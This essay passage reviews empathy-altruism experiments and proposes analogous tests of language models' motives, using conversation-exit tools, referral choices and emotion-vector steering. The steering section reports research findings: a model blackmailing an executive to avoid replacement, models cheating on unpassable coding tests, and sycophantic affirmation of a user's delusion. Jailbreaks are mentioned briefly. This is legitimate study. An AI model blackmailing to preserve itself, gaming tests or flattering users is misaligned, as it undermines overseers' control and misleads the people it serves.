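Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, tested the objection directly in two experiments. They varied how much empathy participants felt and how easy participants thought it would be to stop being aware of the victim's suffering. If empathy leads to helping only because people expect to be troubled afterwards, the extra helping should disappear when they expect to forget. In both experiments, people with high empathy helped more even when they expected to forget. *Premature Release of the Prime*, a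 book chapter that discusses the same objection, adds that some research had already suggested that physical escape brought psychological escape in the earlier experiments.

This is good evidence against the strongest egoistic reading of the Elaine results. The first experiment also suggested that wanting to stop thinking about someone's suffering may be an important motive for helping in its own right. Stocks and colleagues recommend studying it separately.

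Offering an escape of any kind cannot rule out that people help because they are following a norm. Most of the women who saw an Elaine unlike themselves left when they could, so they were not acting on a rule to help anyone in trouble. They might still have accepted a rule to look after people like themselves. Such a rule would have kept the women who saw a similar Elaine in the room, even if none of them wanted her welfare for its own sake.

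### When someone else helps

Some people help because they hope for praise or pride. Offering them an easy way out won't detect this motive, because they gain neither by leaving. To detect it, an experimenter has to have the victim's trouble end without the participant's help. Someone who cares about the victim should be just as pleased by this as by helping in person, while someone who hoped for praise or pride should be disappointed.

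Batson and colleagues tested this in 1988 by measuring mood. They led participants to feel low or high empathy for a person who was about to receive electric shocks. Participants also expected a chance to spare the person without giving anything up or taking any risk themselves. Half of them then learned that, by chance, they would not get to help. In each half, some heard that, by luck, the person no longer faced shocks, while the rest heard that the shocks were still due.

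Among participants with high empathy, mood improved more whenever the victim escaped the shocks, whether or not the participant had done the rescuing. It improved less only among those who could not help and knew that the shocks were still coming. Hearing that the threat had already gone did not lower anyone's mood, as it should have if they had been looking forward to feeling good about themselves for helping. The pattern was not reliable among people with low empathy. These results rely on self-reported mood. Reporting a mood is less demanding than explaining why one helps, but people who know that it is nice to be glad for others could still adjust their answers to fit.

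This test does not rule out a subtler egoistic theory. Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed in 1989 that people who feel empathy help in order to share the joy of the victim's relief. They would feel the same joy if luck or a third person brought the relief, so the results on mood fit this theory as well as they fit altruism. Batson and Shaw accept this. Separating the two theories requires a different change to the experiment, in which some potential helpers expect never to hear how the victim got on.

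Very young children are less likely than students to slant their answers, and researchers don't have to rely on what they say. In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (2012), Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello measured the pupils of two-year-olds, because pupils widen when a person is aroused. The children saw an adult who needed help. Some could help, some watched another adult help, and some saw nobody help. Their arousal was about the same whether they helped or watched someone else help, but different when the adult got no help.

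So the children did not seem to need the credit. This is limited evidence of altruism, though, because the researchers measured the child's own arousal, and a child who only wants an uncomfortable feeling to stop should also calm down when someone else steps in. As the table at the start of this section shows, another person's help satisfies a wish for relief and a concern for the other equally well. An investigator therefore needs both to let someone else help, which excludes the wish for credit, and to let the participant leave, which excludes the wish for relief.

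### An exit for a language model

Developers can give a language model a tool that ends the conversation, so that it can refuse a request and leave. Without the tool, a model that refuses normally still has to answer whatever the user writes next. Its position is close to that of a woman in Elaine's experiment who said no and had to watch eight more trials.

Suppose a user has received several hundred abusive messages from a former partner and wants them sorted by date and type of threat for a police report. The job is legitimate, long and unpleasant. In half of the conversations the model has the exit tool. In half of each set, the user sends the bare request, and in the other half the user also describes what the last year has been like. The researcher counts how often the model finishes the job, and compares what the exit does to that rate:

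| If the model finishes the job because ... | Effect of adding an exit, bare request | Effect of adding an exit, request with the user's story |
|---|---|---|
| it has no other way to end something unpleasant | Large drop | Large drop |
| the story makes it care about this user | Large drop | Little or no drop |
| it cares about all users, story or not | No drop | No drop |
| a rule requires it to finish legitimate jobs | No drop | No drop |
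| training has made finishing a habit | No drop | No drop |

The results would repeat the Elaine pattern only if there were a drop in the second column and no other. If the exit changes nothing anywhere, the results fit constant care, a rule or a habit equally well.

### What models do when they can leave

Nobody seems to have run those four conditions, but researchers have studied how often models leave conversations. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave: a tool, a phrase they could write, and an inserted question about whether they wanted to go on. They tested three small and medium-sized open models on real conversations between people and other chatbots, with a chance to leave after every user message.

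The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the kind of exit. The true rates are probably lower, because models left up to four times as often when the earlier replies came from a different model, and the inserted question produced some exits by mistake. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimate a range of 0.06% to 7%.

They then wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages of the kinds that had led at least one model to leave, and tested many more models on it. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for models with published weights. Most of the messages (1,460) ask for something harmful. A model that leaves a conversation with someone who wants to launch a fraudulent cryptocurrency is not abandoning a person in need, so we can learn little from these rates about why models help.

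Some of the other exits are more relevant to the question. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, left after users correctly pointed out its mistakes, apparently because it lacked confidence in its ability to give accurate information. Models also left conversations about mental health and even writer's block. Qwen's stated reason was difficulty with such an emotional topic. A person who gave that reason would be describing personal distress, and would resemble the women who left Elaine to her shocks. But Ensign and colleagues warn that a model's reports about itself can be unreliable, and Qwen may be reproducing an excuse that is common in human writing.

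The study also supports the distinction between refusing and leaving. The clearest evidence is that jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get a model past its safety rules, made two Qwen models refuse less but leave more. With some jailbreaks, up to 34% of BailBench cases combined leaving with no refusal, compared with 0–2% normally. When researchers edited one of these models to weaken its tendency to refuse, that combination rose from 3% to as much as 31%, though only with some kinds of exit. These results might suggest that a model leaves when it is unable to refuse.

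Those percentages are partly estimates. A model that uses the tool may write nothing else, so for two of the three kinds of exit nobody could see whether it would have refused. Ensign and colleagues measured refusals in separate runs without an exit. For each message, they multiplied the share of those runs without a refusal by the share of runs with an exit in which the model left. Suppose a model would refuse a message half the time and leaves in exactly those cases. The true rate of leaving when it would not have refused is zero, but the multiplication gives 25%. The error is small for a message that the model almost never refuses.

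Anthropic has released a feature that lets two of its Claude models end some conversations. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) reports that in tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could, and showed "apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content. These behaviors occurred mainly when users persisted after repeated refusals. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether models have welfare that matters, but it introduced the feature mainly in case they do. If Claude ends a conversation, the user can start a new one immediately.

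In October 2026 Anthropic went further and banned cruelty towards its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic enforces the ban mainly by having Claude end the conversation.

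Researchers have begun to use the exit as a routine measure. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses BailBench to check the welfare of models after training has changed their character. Each model answers every message ten times, which makes 16,300 conversations, and after each answer a well-being check offers it the chance to leave. The same check follows 59 innocuous messages, after which a well-behaved model should never leave. This control would be just as useful in a test of motives, because a model that leaves harmless conversations is not leaving to escape anything.

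### Why an exit reveals less in a model

Elaine's observers were upset, and leaving relieved them. Nobody has shown that a model feels any distress that leaving could relieve, as Anthropic acknowledges with the word "apparent." If reading hundreds of threats doesn't distress the model, then staying to sort them is no evidence of concern for the user, just as staying would have been no evidence of concern for Elaine if watching her hadn't upset the observers.

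Behaviour could fill part of the gap. In the 1981 study, women took the exit when Elaine seemed different from them, which showed that the exit was attractive. If a model often abandoned the bare list of threats but stayed for the user who told her story, something about the job would be repelling it, whether or not it felt anything. A later section discusses what that could be, and whether a job can be a real burden to a model at all.

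An easy exit works better for a model than for a person in one respect. The objection that people go on thinking about the victim after they leave applies much less to a model, which normally can't do so once the conversation ends, unless the product stores memories between chats. But as with people, it is the model's expectations that matter, and a model trained on human writing may well expect to keep thinking about the victim.

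The bigger obstacle is that models help almost all the time. If a model leaves 2% of conversations, an exit can lower its rate of helping by about two percentage points at most, compared with 45 in Elaine's experiment. A researcher could detect such small differences by running more conversations, which are inexpensive with a model. About 2,300 in each condition would give an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate of leaving from a 1% rate. But the result would concern only the few conversations the model leaves, and would reveal almost nothing about why it helps in the other 98%. A researcher would do better to look for tasks so unpleasant that the model finishes only about half of them. Batson's 1983 study is a reason for caution here too, because a task that is unpleasant enough can hide concern that exists.

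Ensign and colleagues thought models' exits from conversations were worth studying because training had not deliberately shaped them, so they might reflect preferences that arose by accident. That is harder to assume once a developer makes the exit a product feature and sets rules for when the model may use it. Ensign and colleagues report that the description of Claude Opus 4's tool said to use it only as a last resort, after many attempts at redirection, and to warn the user first. It also ruled out using the tool in any case of potential self-harm, mental health crisis or violent harm. Anthropic likewise directs Claude not to end a conversation with someone who might be at imminent risk.

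These rules are sensible for a product, but they forbid Claude to leave a person in serious trouble, who is the nearest equivalent to Elaine and therefore the case the experiment has to test. If Claude stays with that person, its instructions explain why. Instructions can also make a model leave. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was once instructed to stop responding and end the conversation whenever it was in a confrontation with the user, and users complained that it did so too often. An observer who didn't know about those instructions might have thought the chatbot was thin-skinned.

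A researcher with access to the model can remove the instructions, which would help, but removing what the model learned in training is much harder. A model that has learned never to give up on a user in distress and a model that cares about the user will both stay whatever the tool's description says, so staying does not distinguish them.

In language models, the results depend heavily on the kind of exit. Ensign and colleagues found that the same model left different conversations depending on whether it could leave by calling a tool, writing a set phrase or answering a question. They point out that human preferences also shift with the wording of a question. Still, Batson's group used two kinds of exit and found the same pattern with both. A researcher who tried only one kind on a model could easily mistake an effect of that exit for a motive.

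### Handing the user to a better helper

A researcher could instead let the model pass the user to someone who can help more. This follows the 1988 experiment on mood, except that the researcher would observe the model's choice and would not need to ask how it feels. Batson and Shaw hold that helping personally and effective help from someone else are equally good ways to reach an altruist's goal. If the other person would help more effectively, an altruist should prefer that.

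The researcher would vary how good the other helper is. A user with a difficult tax problem might be able to reach an experienced accountant, or only a simple program that knows less than the model does. The motives then lead to different choices:

| What the model is after | The other helper is better | The other helper is worse |
|---|---|---|
| The user's welfare | Hands the user over | Keeps the user |
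| Its grader's approval | Does what the grader rewards | Does what the grader rewards |
| An end to an unpleasant conversation | Hands the user over | Hands the user over |
| Obedience to a rule about referring people | Hands the user over | Hands the user over |

To tell the first two rows apart, the researcher would also have to vary what the model believes about its grader, for instance with invented documents like those of Højmark and colleagues.

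This test has clear advantages over the exit. It does not require the model to be in distress. It does require a caring model to stop helping at the right moment, which a merely habitual helper would not do. Near-universal helping is less of a problem, because a model that always helps must still choose between two ways of doing it. The egoist who wants to share the other person's joy is also less of a worry, since a model that hands a user over will usually never learn what happened next.

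Chatbots already face a version of this choice when users mention suicide. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots. In each, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity and turned down outside help each time the chatbot recommended it. The researchers counted how many times the user refused before the chatbot stopped recommending help. The user then changed the subject, and the researchers checked whether the chatbot recommended help again unprompted. They also used another model, Grok 4.3, to judge how often each chatbot presented itself as the user's source of support.

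The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help, with companies' flagship models at both ends of the range. All four Claude models were among the quickest to stop, along with models from the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families. Older and newer versions in the same line also differed, OpenAI's by a large amount, so developers' training choices probably account for much of the behaviour.

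Whether a chatbot kept suggesting outside help does not show whether it was caring or possessive. One chatbot may repeat a hotline number because a rule requires it, long after the number has stopped being useful to the user. Another may drop the subject because it respects a clear refusal, because it does whatever users ask, or because it would rather keep the conversation for itself. The study was not designed to separate these explanations and could not do so, because the outside help was presumably always better than the chatbot and it did not vary what a grader wanted.

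Referral scripts are the main threat to the better-helper test, because so many models have learned to recommend professionals. Researchers therefore need to vary the quality of the other helper. A model following a script should send the user to the accountant and to the useless program alike, as long as both carry the right label. The model must also judge correctly which helper is better. If it overrates itself, it will keep users it would have referred had it known the other helper was better, and a researcher could mistake poor self-knowledge for a wish for credit. A simple check is to ask the model beforehand to predict how well each helper would do.

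With those precautions, offering a model the chance to hand over to another helper is the more useful test. It still doesn't distinguish concern for the user from a principle of getting every user the best available help, because both lead to the same choice, whichever helper is better.

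## Raising and lowering empathy

Batson's experiments compare people who feel a lot of empathic concern for someone in need with people who feel little. Empathic concern is a warm emotion directed at the other person, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness. In-Mind describes it as feeling for someone rather than feeling as they do. A parent can feel it for a child who is afraid of the dark without being afraid too. Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that this emotion produces an altruistic motive. To test it, an experimenter has to change how much empathic concern people feel while changing as little else as possible.

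### Instructions, similarity and videos

Most experimenters use written instructions to raise or lower empathy. Before participants hear a broadcast about someone in trouble, they read instructions to imagine how that person feels, to imagine how they themselves would feel in the same situation, or to stay "objective and detached". Toi and Batson made the method popular in 1982 with their study of Carol, the student with two broken legs.

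Experimenters can also make the person in need seem similar to the participant, as Batson's group did with Elaine's questionnaire. Batson later questioned whether similarity to oneself is what matters. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he suggests that tenderness towards strangers is an extension of parental care. If so, that tenderness should depend on how much a stranger resembles one's children, and it can extend even to pets. A third method is to show people a video of someone suffering.

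Whichever method they use, researchers need a manipulation check, which measures whether the method had its intended effect. Participants usually read a list of adjectives and rate how strongly they feel each one. The adjectives for empathic concern include sympathetic, compassionate, warm, softhearted and tender. Adjectives such as upset, alarmed and distressed measure personal distress, which people can relieve by leaving if leaving is easy. Researchers mix in other adjectives, then average the ratings within each group to get a score for that emotion. Several research groups have found that the empathy score is reliable and distinct from the scores for distress and sadness.

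If an instruction raised empathic concern and distress equally, either could explain the extra helping. Asking people to imagine themselves in the situation makes this ambiguity more likely, since they may dwell on their own discomfort.

### Does imagining raise empathy?

For decades researchers mostly compared people who imagined the other's feelings with people who stayed objective. That comparison can't show whether imagining raises empathy or detachment lowers it. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) separated these by collecting 177 results from 85 papers, including experiments with a group that received no special instructions. It measured each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups.

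| Comparison | Results pooled | Difference in empathic concern (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine the other's feelings, against stay objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Imagine oneself in the situation, against stay objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| No instructions, against stay objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagine the other's feelings, against imagine oneself | 19 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
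| Imagine the other's feelings, against no instructions | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |

Telling people to stay objective lowers their empathic concern by almost half a standard deviation, but telling them to imagine the other person's feelings adds little or nothing to the concern they would feel anyway.

A large online experiment that McAuliffe, McCullough and others published in 2018 found much the same. They had registered their plan in advance and put between 153 and 169 people in each of four groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, people without instructions averaged 5.67 for empathic concern and people who tried to stay objective averaged 5.07:

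g = (5.67 − 5.07) / 1.18 ≈ 0.51

Imagining the other's feelings raised the score by only 0.19 standard deviations over no instructions.

The comparison between imagining and staying objective has the most studies, but publication bias has probably inflated its results the most. Of its 107 results, 90 were statistically significant, although only 43 of the studies were large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This suggests that some nonsignificant results were never published. McAuliffe and colleagues estimated the effect in nine ways, most of which correct for such bias, and got estimates from 0.05 to 0.68. When they compared receiving no instructions with staying objective, the nine estimates ranged only from 0.36 to 0.53. They think the true effect of staying objective is probably medium-sized, though one of the harsher corrections leaves some doubt.

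Given these findings, many of Batson's "high-empathy" participants probably felt what anyone would have felt, while the "low-empathy" participants were holding back. The two groups still differed, so they can still be compared. But besides lowering empathy, an instruction to stay detached may make people pay less attention to the victim's need, or lead them to think the experimenter would rather they didn't get involved. Either effect could reduce helping on its own. Including a group without instructions helps guard against this problem, but most of the older experiments didn't have one.

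### Does more empathy lead to more giving?

In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2019) tested whether inducing empathy makes people more generous. At the University of Cologne, 474 people played the dictator in a dictator game. Each had €10 and could either keep €8 and give €2 to the recipient or split the money equally. About half first spent five minutes writing three sentences on how the recipient felt and how the decision would affect the recipient. The others wrote about the previous day's weather.

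The writing task raised reported empathy by 0.39 standard deviations but had no clear effect on giving. Among dictators who had written about the recipient, 37% chose the equal split, compared with 31% of the rest. If the task had no effect, a gap at least that wide would occur about 15% of the time. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to 15 percentage points, so the experiment is evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a modest one.

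Lönnqvist and Walkowitz suggest that empathy is too weak to compete with real money. In an earlier experiment by Batson's group, empathy did increase cooperation, but the stakes averaged 50 cents and each condition had only ten people. Another possible reason is that empathic concern is a response to need, and an anonymous student who is about to receive either €2 or €5 has no obvious need. Even after the writing task, the dictators' empathy averaged only 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

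The results differ greatly when the recipients are suffering. Klimecki, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, showed 50 people 44 short documentary videos and let them share money with the people in each one. Half of the videos showed someone suffering, such as a child in an orphanage, and half showed everyday activities. Participants gave away 71% of their money after the videos of suffering and 31% after the others. They gave 43% in an ordinary dictator game without a video. The people whose empathy rose most from the everyday videos to the videos of suffering also increased their giving most, and this relationship accounted for 41% of the variation in the increase. Negative feelings did not help predict giving once Klimecki and colleagues took empathy into account, which fits giving out of concern better than giving to relieve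 one's own distress.

However, the videos changed the recipients' need along with the participants' feelings. Someone who follows a rule to give to those who have least would also give more to an orphan than to two people chatting. The participants rated their empathy on a second viewing, after they had decided what to give, so they may have inferred how much they cared from how generous they had been. Because everyone saw both kinds of video many times, they could also easily have guessed what the researchers expected. A better test would show everyone the same child and ask only some of them to stay objective.

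Arousing any strong emotion may also increase helping. Farrelly and Bennett, in *Empathy leads to increased online charitable behaviour when time is the currency*, found that people spent longer on an online task that earned rice for charity after an empathy induction, but also after an anger induction. A researcher who wants to show that empathy in particular increases helping needs a comparison group that feels some other strong emotion.

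People also don't need empathy to be generous. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues studied 65 people who had donated organs to strangers, 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, and 176 members of the general public. The organ donors generally stood out for empathic ability and the effective altruists for reasoning. Each ability independently predicted more impartial and more effective helping. The study compared existing groups, so it can't show what caused the difference, but it is a reason to expect that some people will keep helping after an experimenter has lowered their empathy.

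### Being like someone and being someone

Even if empathy leads people to help, their motive may not be altruistic. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, argued that the conditions that produce empathic concern, such as closeness and taking another's perspective, also make people see more of themselves in the other person. They called this shared identity "oneness". If helpers see part of themselves in the person in need, they are partly helping themselves.

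In the first of three studies, 90 students each thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose one of seven levels of help, from none, to giving the person an apartment guide, to housing them for days or longer. They also rated their empathic concern, distress, sadness and sense of oneness with the person. In all three studies, empathic concern stopped predicting willingness to help once the researchers took oneness into account.

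These results are weaker than they look. The students only said what they would do, so they gave up nothing by offering to help. Most people also think they owe more to a sibling than to a near stranger, so a rating of oneness might reflect duty as well as closeness. And when two feelings rise and fall together, whichever one the questionnaire measures more accurately may look like the cause in a statistical analysis.

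Batson and colleagues replied the same year, pointing to confounding factors in the studies and reporting new experiments whose results fitted the empathy-altruism hypothesis. Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues answered in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?* (1997) that the new experiments had not measured alternative explanations properly, and that empathy alone leads at best to superficial help. Researchers also disagree about whether taking someone's perspective increases the overlap between self and other. *Empathic merging of selves*, a review chapter, describes conflicting findings and problems with the measures.

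In *Egoism, Empathy, and Self-Other Merging*, the philosopher Joshua May (2011) asks what a helper would have to want and believe for merging to make the help self-interested. On his account, a desire is altruistic if it is ultimate and can be satisfied only by a benefit to someone the person sees as distinct from themselves. A woman who wants Elaine's shocks to stop, for Elaine's sake, has such a desire. For it to be egoistic, she would have to believe that she is Elaine and so exists in two bodies. May finds it wildly implausible that ordinary people believe this, even unconsciously. The belief would also make her offer to trade places with Elaine pointless, since she would think the shocks were hers either way.

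Cialdini and colleagues say that they mean a merging of identities, not of bodies. But if the woman merely sees something of herself in Elaine, Elaine is still somebody else, and wanting her to be all right is still altruistic. The likeness explains why the woman cares more about Elaine than about another stranger, but it doesn't change whom she wants to benefit. If she instead helps because Elaine's pain hurts her too, her motive is to relieve her own distress, and she should be able to do that by leaving if leaving is easy.

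Cialdini and colleagues also argue from evolution that people who help relatives and friends promote their own genes in other people's bodies. That would explain how people came to care about those close to them, but it concerns altruism in the biologist's sense, not what people ultimately want.

The merging argument therefore gives little support to egoism. Batson could still be wrong about the cause if a sense of oneness, rather than empathic concern, produces the desire to help. Cialdini and colleagues also made a criticism that doesn't depend on merging. Batson's group ruled out selfish motives one at a time, in different situations, so the helping in each experiment might come from a selfish motive that experiment didn't rule out. For example, guilt might explain the helping in the experiment on sadness. To rule out egoism as a whole, an experiment has to rule out several selfish motives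 at once.

### Asking a model to imagine

Researchers can try to raise a language model's empathy by telling it in the prompt to imagine someone's feelings. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that model agents often chose a fair split in the dictator game, where one player decides how to share money, but that the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, significantly affected their choices. Some prompts, however, tell the model how to behave. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two prompts that differ by one word, describing the model as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. If the model gives away more money with the "generous" prompt, it may only be following instructions.

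A prompt can ask a model to take another person's perspective without mentioning generosity. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) uses two kinds of prompt in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. One kind asks the model to describe the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions. The other tells the model what sort of person it is, such as a selfless one willing to give everything to others.

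Even the first kind may work as an instruction to be kind. Post-training rewards models for working out what users want, and a user who brings up somebody's feelings probably wants the model to be considerate. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) found that models expressed stronger intentions to help where people normally expect help, and weaker ones when helping was costly. A mention of feelings could therefore also make a model more generous just by signalling that people would expect help.

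A researcher could test whether a model is imagining the recipient's feelings or taking the instruction as a hint to be generous by choosing a recipient who would find a large gift humiliating, such as a proud former colleague. Imagining her feelings should reduce giving, while taking the hint should increase it. The researcher could also ask the model to imagine the feelings of a bystander who gets nothing either way. If this raises giving as much as imagining the recipient's feelings does, the increase comes from the mention of feelings, not from taking the recipient's perspective. As in experiments with people, there should also be a condition without instructions, because "stay objective" may work as an instruction to ignore the recipient.

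### Changing the representation instead

Researchers can avoid instructions altogether by changing what happens inside the network. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for patterns in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. They had the model write 1,200 very short stories for each of 171 emotion words. In each story a character felt the emotion, but the text was not allowed to name it. They then ran the stories through the model and calculated a vector, or list of numbers, for each emotion:

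emotion vector = average activations for that emotion's stories − average activations across all the emotions

They also subtracted patterns common in emotionally neutral text. A researcher can use such a vector to measure how active an emotion concept is, or add it to the activations to strengthen the concept (steering). The measurements respond to more than emotional words. When a user claimed to have taken a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the claimed dose rose to a dangerous level, although only the number in the message changed.

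Steering had large effects on behaviour. In one test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Moderate steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, while the same amount towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues used the early version because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Another experiment used programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers moved from steering against "desperate" to steering towards it.

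The "loving" vector gave the result closest to empathy. A user wrote that their paintings predicted disasters and that they were now scared to paint. Without steering, the model politely explained why coincidences can look like predictions and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. With strong steering towards "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift and encouraged the user to keep painting with intention. Steering against "loving" made it reject the belief more bluntly. More generally, steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

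The "loving" vector made the model warmer and, in this case, less helpful. Someone who wanted the painter to be well would not have confirmed a frightening delusion. Affection can cloud people's judgment too, so the vector may still have something to do with concern. But the result shows that researchers can't treat warmer language as a sign that a model is pursuing the user's welfare.

The list of 171 words includes "sympathetic" and "compassionate" as well as "upset", "alarmed" and "distressed", so researchers could build a version of Batson's two scales from existing vectors. The model represents the current speaker's emotions and the other party's emotions in almost unrelated directions. To imitate empathic concern, a researcher should therefore strengthen compassion in the model's own turn, not its representation of the user's sadness. Neither kind of representation is specific to Claude,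 because the model uses the same ones for users and for characters in stories.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) therefore treats the findings as evidence of emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions". Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The comparison also suggests a problem for testing motives, because adding a compassion vector might make the model play a compassionate character, much as telling it to be kind would.

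Steering therefore needs its own controls. A researcher should steer just as strongly towards joy and distress, because if any emotion produced the same change in helping, that change would be weak evidence about compassion. In the blackmail test, steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. The researcher should also check that the model still understands the situation and can do the task. The tests should include cases like the painter's, in which a warm answer and a helpful one differ.

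### A manipulation check without self-report

Psychologists check whether an empathy induction worked by asking people how they feel, but people may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz raise this worry about participants in their own dictator game, who rated how caring they felt just after writing about the recipient's feelings. The problem is worse with a language model, because developers train how it talks about feelings, so it may profess compassion whether or not the prompt changed anything else. A lack of emotional language is no more reliable as evidence of the model's state. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered a model towards "desperate", it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. They warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may teach it to conceal them.

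An internal measurement is a better check. The researcher would prompt the model to imagine the recipient's feelings, then measure the compassion vector just before the model answers. The vector should become more active as the recipient's need grows, even if the wording hardly changes, and its activity should rise more than that of the distress or joy vectors. A prompt that only tells the model to be generous should increase giving without activating the compassion vector as much.

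Training can affect this measurement too. Post-training made Claude's "gloomy" and "brooding" vectors more active and its "enthusiastic" vector less active. Vector activity just before an answer also predicts the answer's emotional tone (a correlation of 0.87), so a high reading for compassion may only mean the model is about to write something kind. Asking the model for only a number, such as how much to give away, leaves less room for tone.

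The most informative check is to suppress the compassion vector and repeat the experiment with the same prompt. If giving falls to its level without the prompt, and suppressing other emotions doesn't have the same effect, the prompt worked through the model's representation of compassion. If giving stays high, the prompt probably worked as an instruction, or through a representation the researcher has not found.

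## Hiding the choice from judgment

Empathy could increase helping simply by making people expect blame if they refuse. Archer, Diaz-Loving and colleagues (1981), in *The Role of Dispositional Empathy and Social Evaluation*, proposed that an account of how empathy leads to helping should include people's expectation of being judged. In the egoistic version of this idea, people have learned that others condemn a refusal most harshly when the situation calls for sympathy, so they help to protect their reputation. An experimenter can test this by keeping the choice secret, which removes the risk of blame for refusing but leaves the other person's need unchanged.

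### Letters from Janet

Fultz, Batson and colleagues ran such a test in 1986. The participants were women students who thought they had joined a study of how people form impressions. Each read confidential notes from another student, Janet Arnold, a first-year from out of state who wrote that she was very lonely and hoped to find a friend. To keep empathy low, the researchers told half of the women to read as objectively as possible and concentrate on how Janet got her message across. They told the others to imagine how Janet felt.

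After filling in a form about her impressions and feelings, the participant unexpectedly learned that a professor wanted volunteers for another study, on long-term relationships. Volunteers would meet Janet and then describe in regular phone interviews how the friendship was developing. Anyone willing to take part said how much time she would spend with Janet over the next month.

For half of the women, the researchers made it seem that nobody would know if they refused. Janet's notes came in a sealed envelope, and the participant learned that nobody else would read them. The participant's questionnaires were anonymous. She returned her answer to the professor in another sealed envelope, and he had apparently not seen the notes, so he would not know that Janet needed a friend. According to the invitation, Janet would hear about it only if the participant wanted to meet her. For the other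 half, the experimenter was going to read the notes and compare them with the questionnaire, the participant had no envelope for her answer, and Janet would find out if the participant turned her down.

The researchers scored each offer from 0, for no meeting, to 4, for more than ten hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* gives the predictions of both theories and the average scores:

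| Who would know about a refusal | Empathy | Prediction if people fear blame | Prediction if empathy produces altruism | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter and Janet | Low | Low | Low | 0.67 |
| The experimenter and Janet | High | High | High | 1.71 |
| Nobody | Low | Low | Low | 1.29 |
| Nobody | High | Low | High | 2.44 |

The theories disagree only about the last row. If empathy increases helping through fear of blame, its effect should vanish when nobody will know:

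effect of empathy when a refusal is public: 1.71 − 0.67 = 1.04

effect of empathy when a refusal is secret: 2.44 − 1.29 = 1.15

The effect of empathy was about as large in secret as in public. Both groups offered less in public, but Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2025) report in *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* that only the effect of empathy was statistically significant. In a companion study, Fultz and colleagues measured empathy instead of changing it, and kept every refusal secret. Again, women who reported more empathy were more willing to help.

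Making a refusal public exposed the participant to blame, but it also meant that Janet, a lonely student, would learn that someone had turned her down. A woman who cared about Janet would want to spare her that. This weakness in the design would have mattered if offers had risen in public, because concern for Janet could have explained the rise as well as fear of blame could.

### A replication with 280 students

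McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated the experiment with 280 undergraduates and registered their plan in advance. They included men, who read a letter from "Mark", and they let everyone offer between zero and ten hours. Neither the instruction to imagine the writer's feelings nor the secrecy significantly changed how many hours people offered.

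This does not count heavily against the original result, because the instruction had so little effect on empathy. It raised reported empathic concern by 0.36 points, about a third of a standard deviation, and each extra point of concern went with about 0.48 more hours. The instruction could therefore be expected to add very little time through empathy:

0.36 × 0.48 ≈ 0.17 hours, or about ten minutes

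The margin of error on the instruction's total effect was about 40 minutes in either direction, so a ten-minute effect would have been undetectable. Yamamoto and Hashimoto also attribute the failure to an instruction that did not work as intended.

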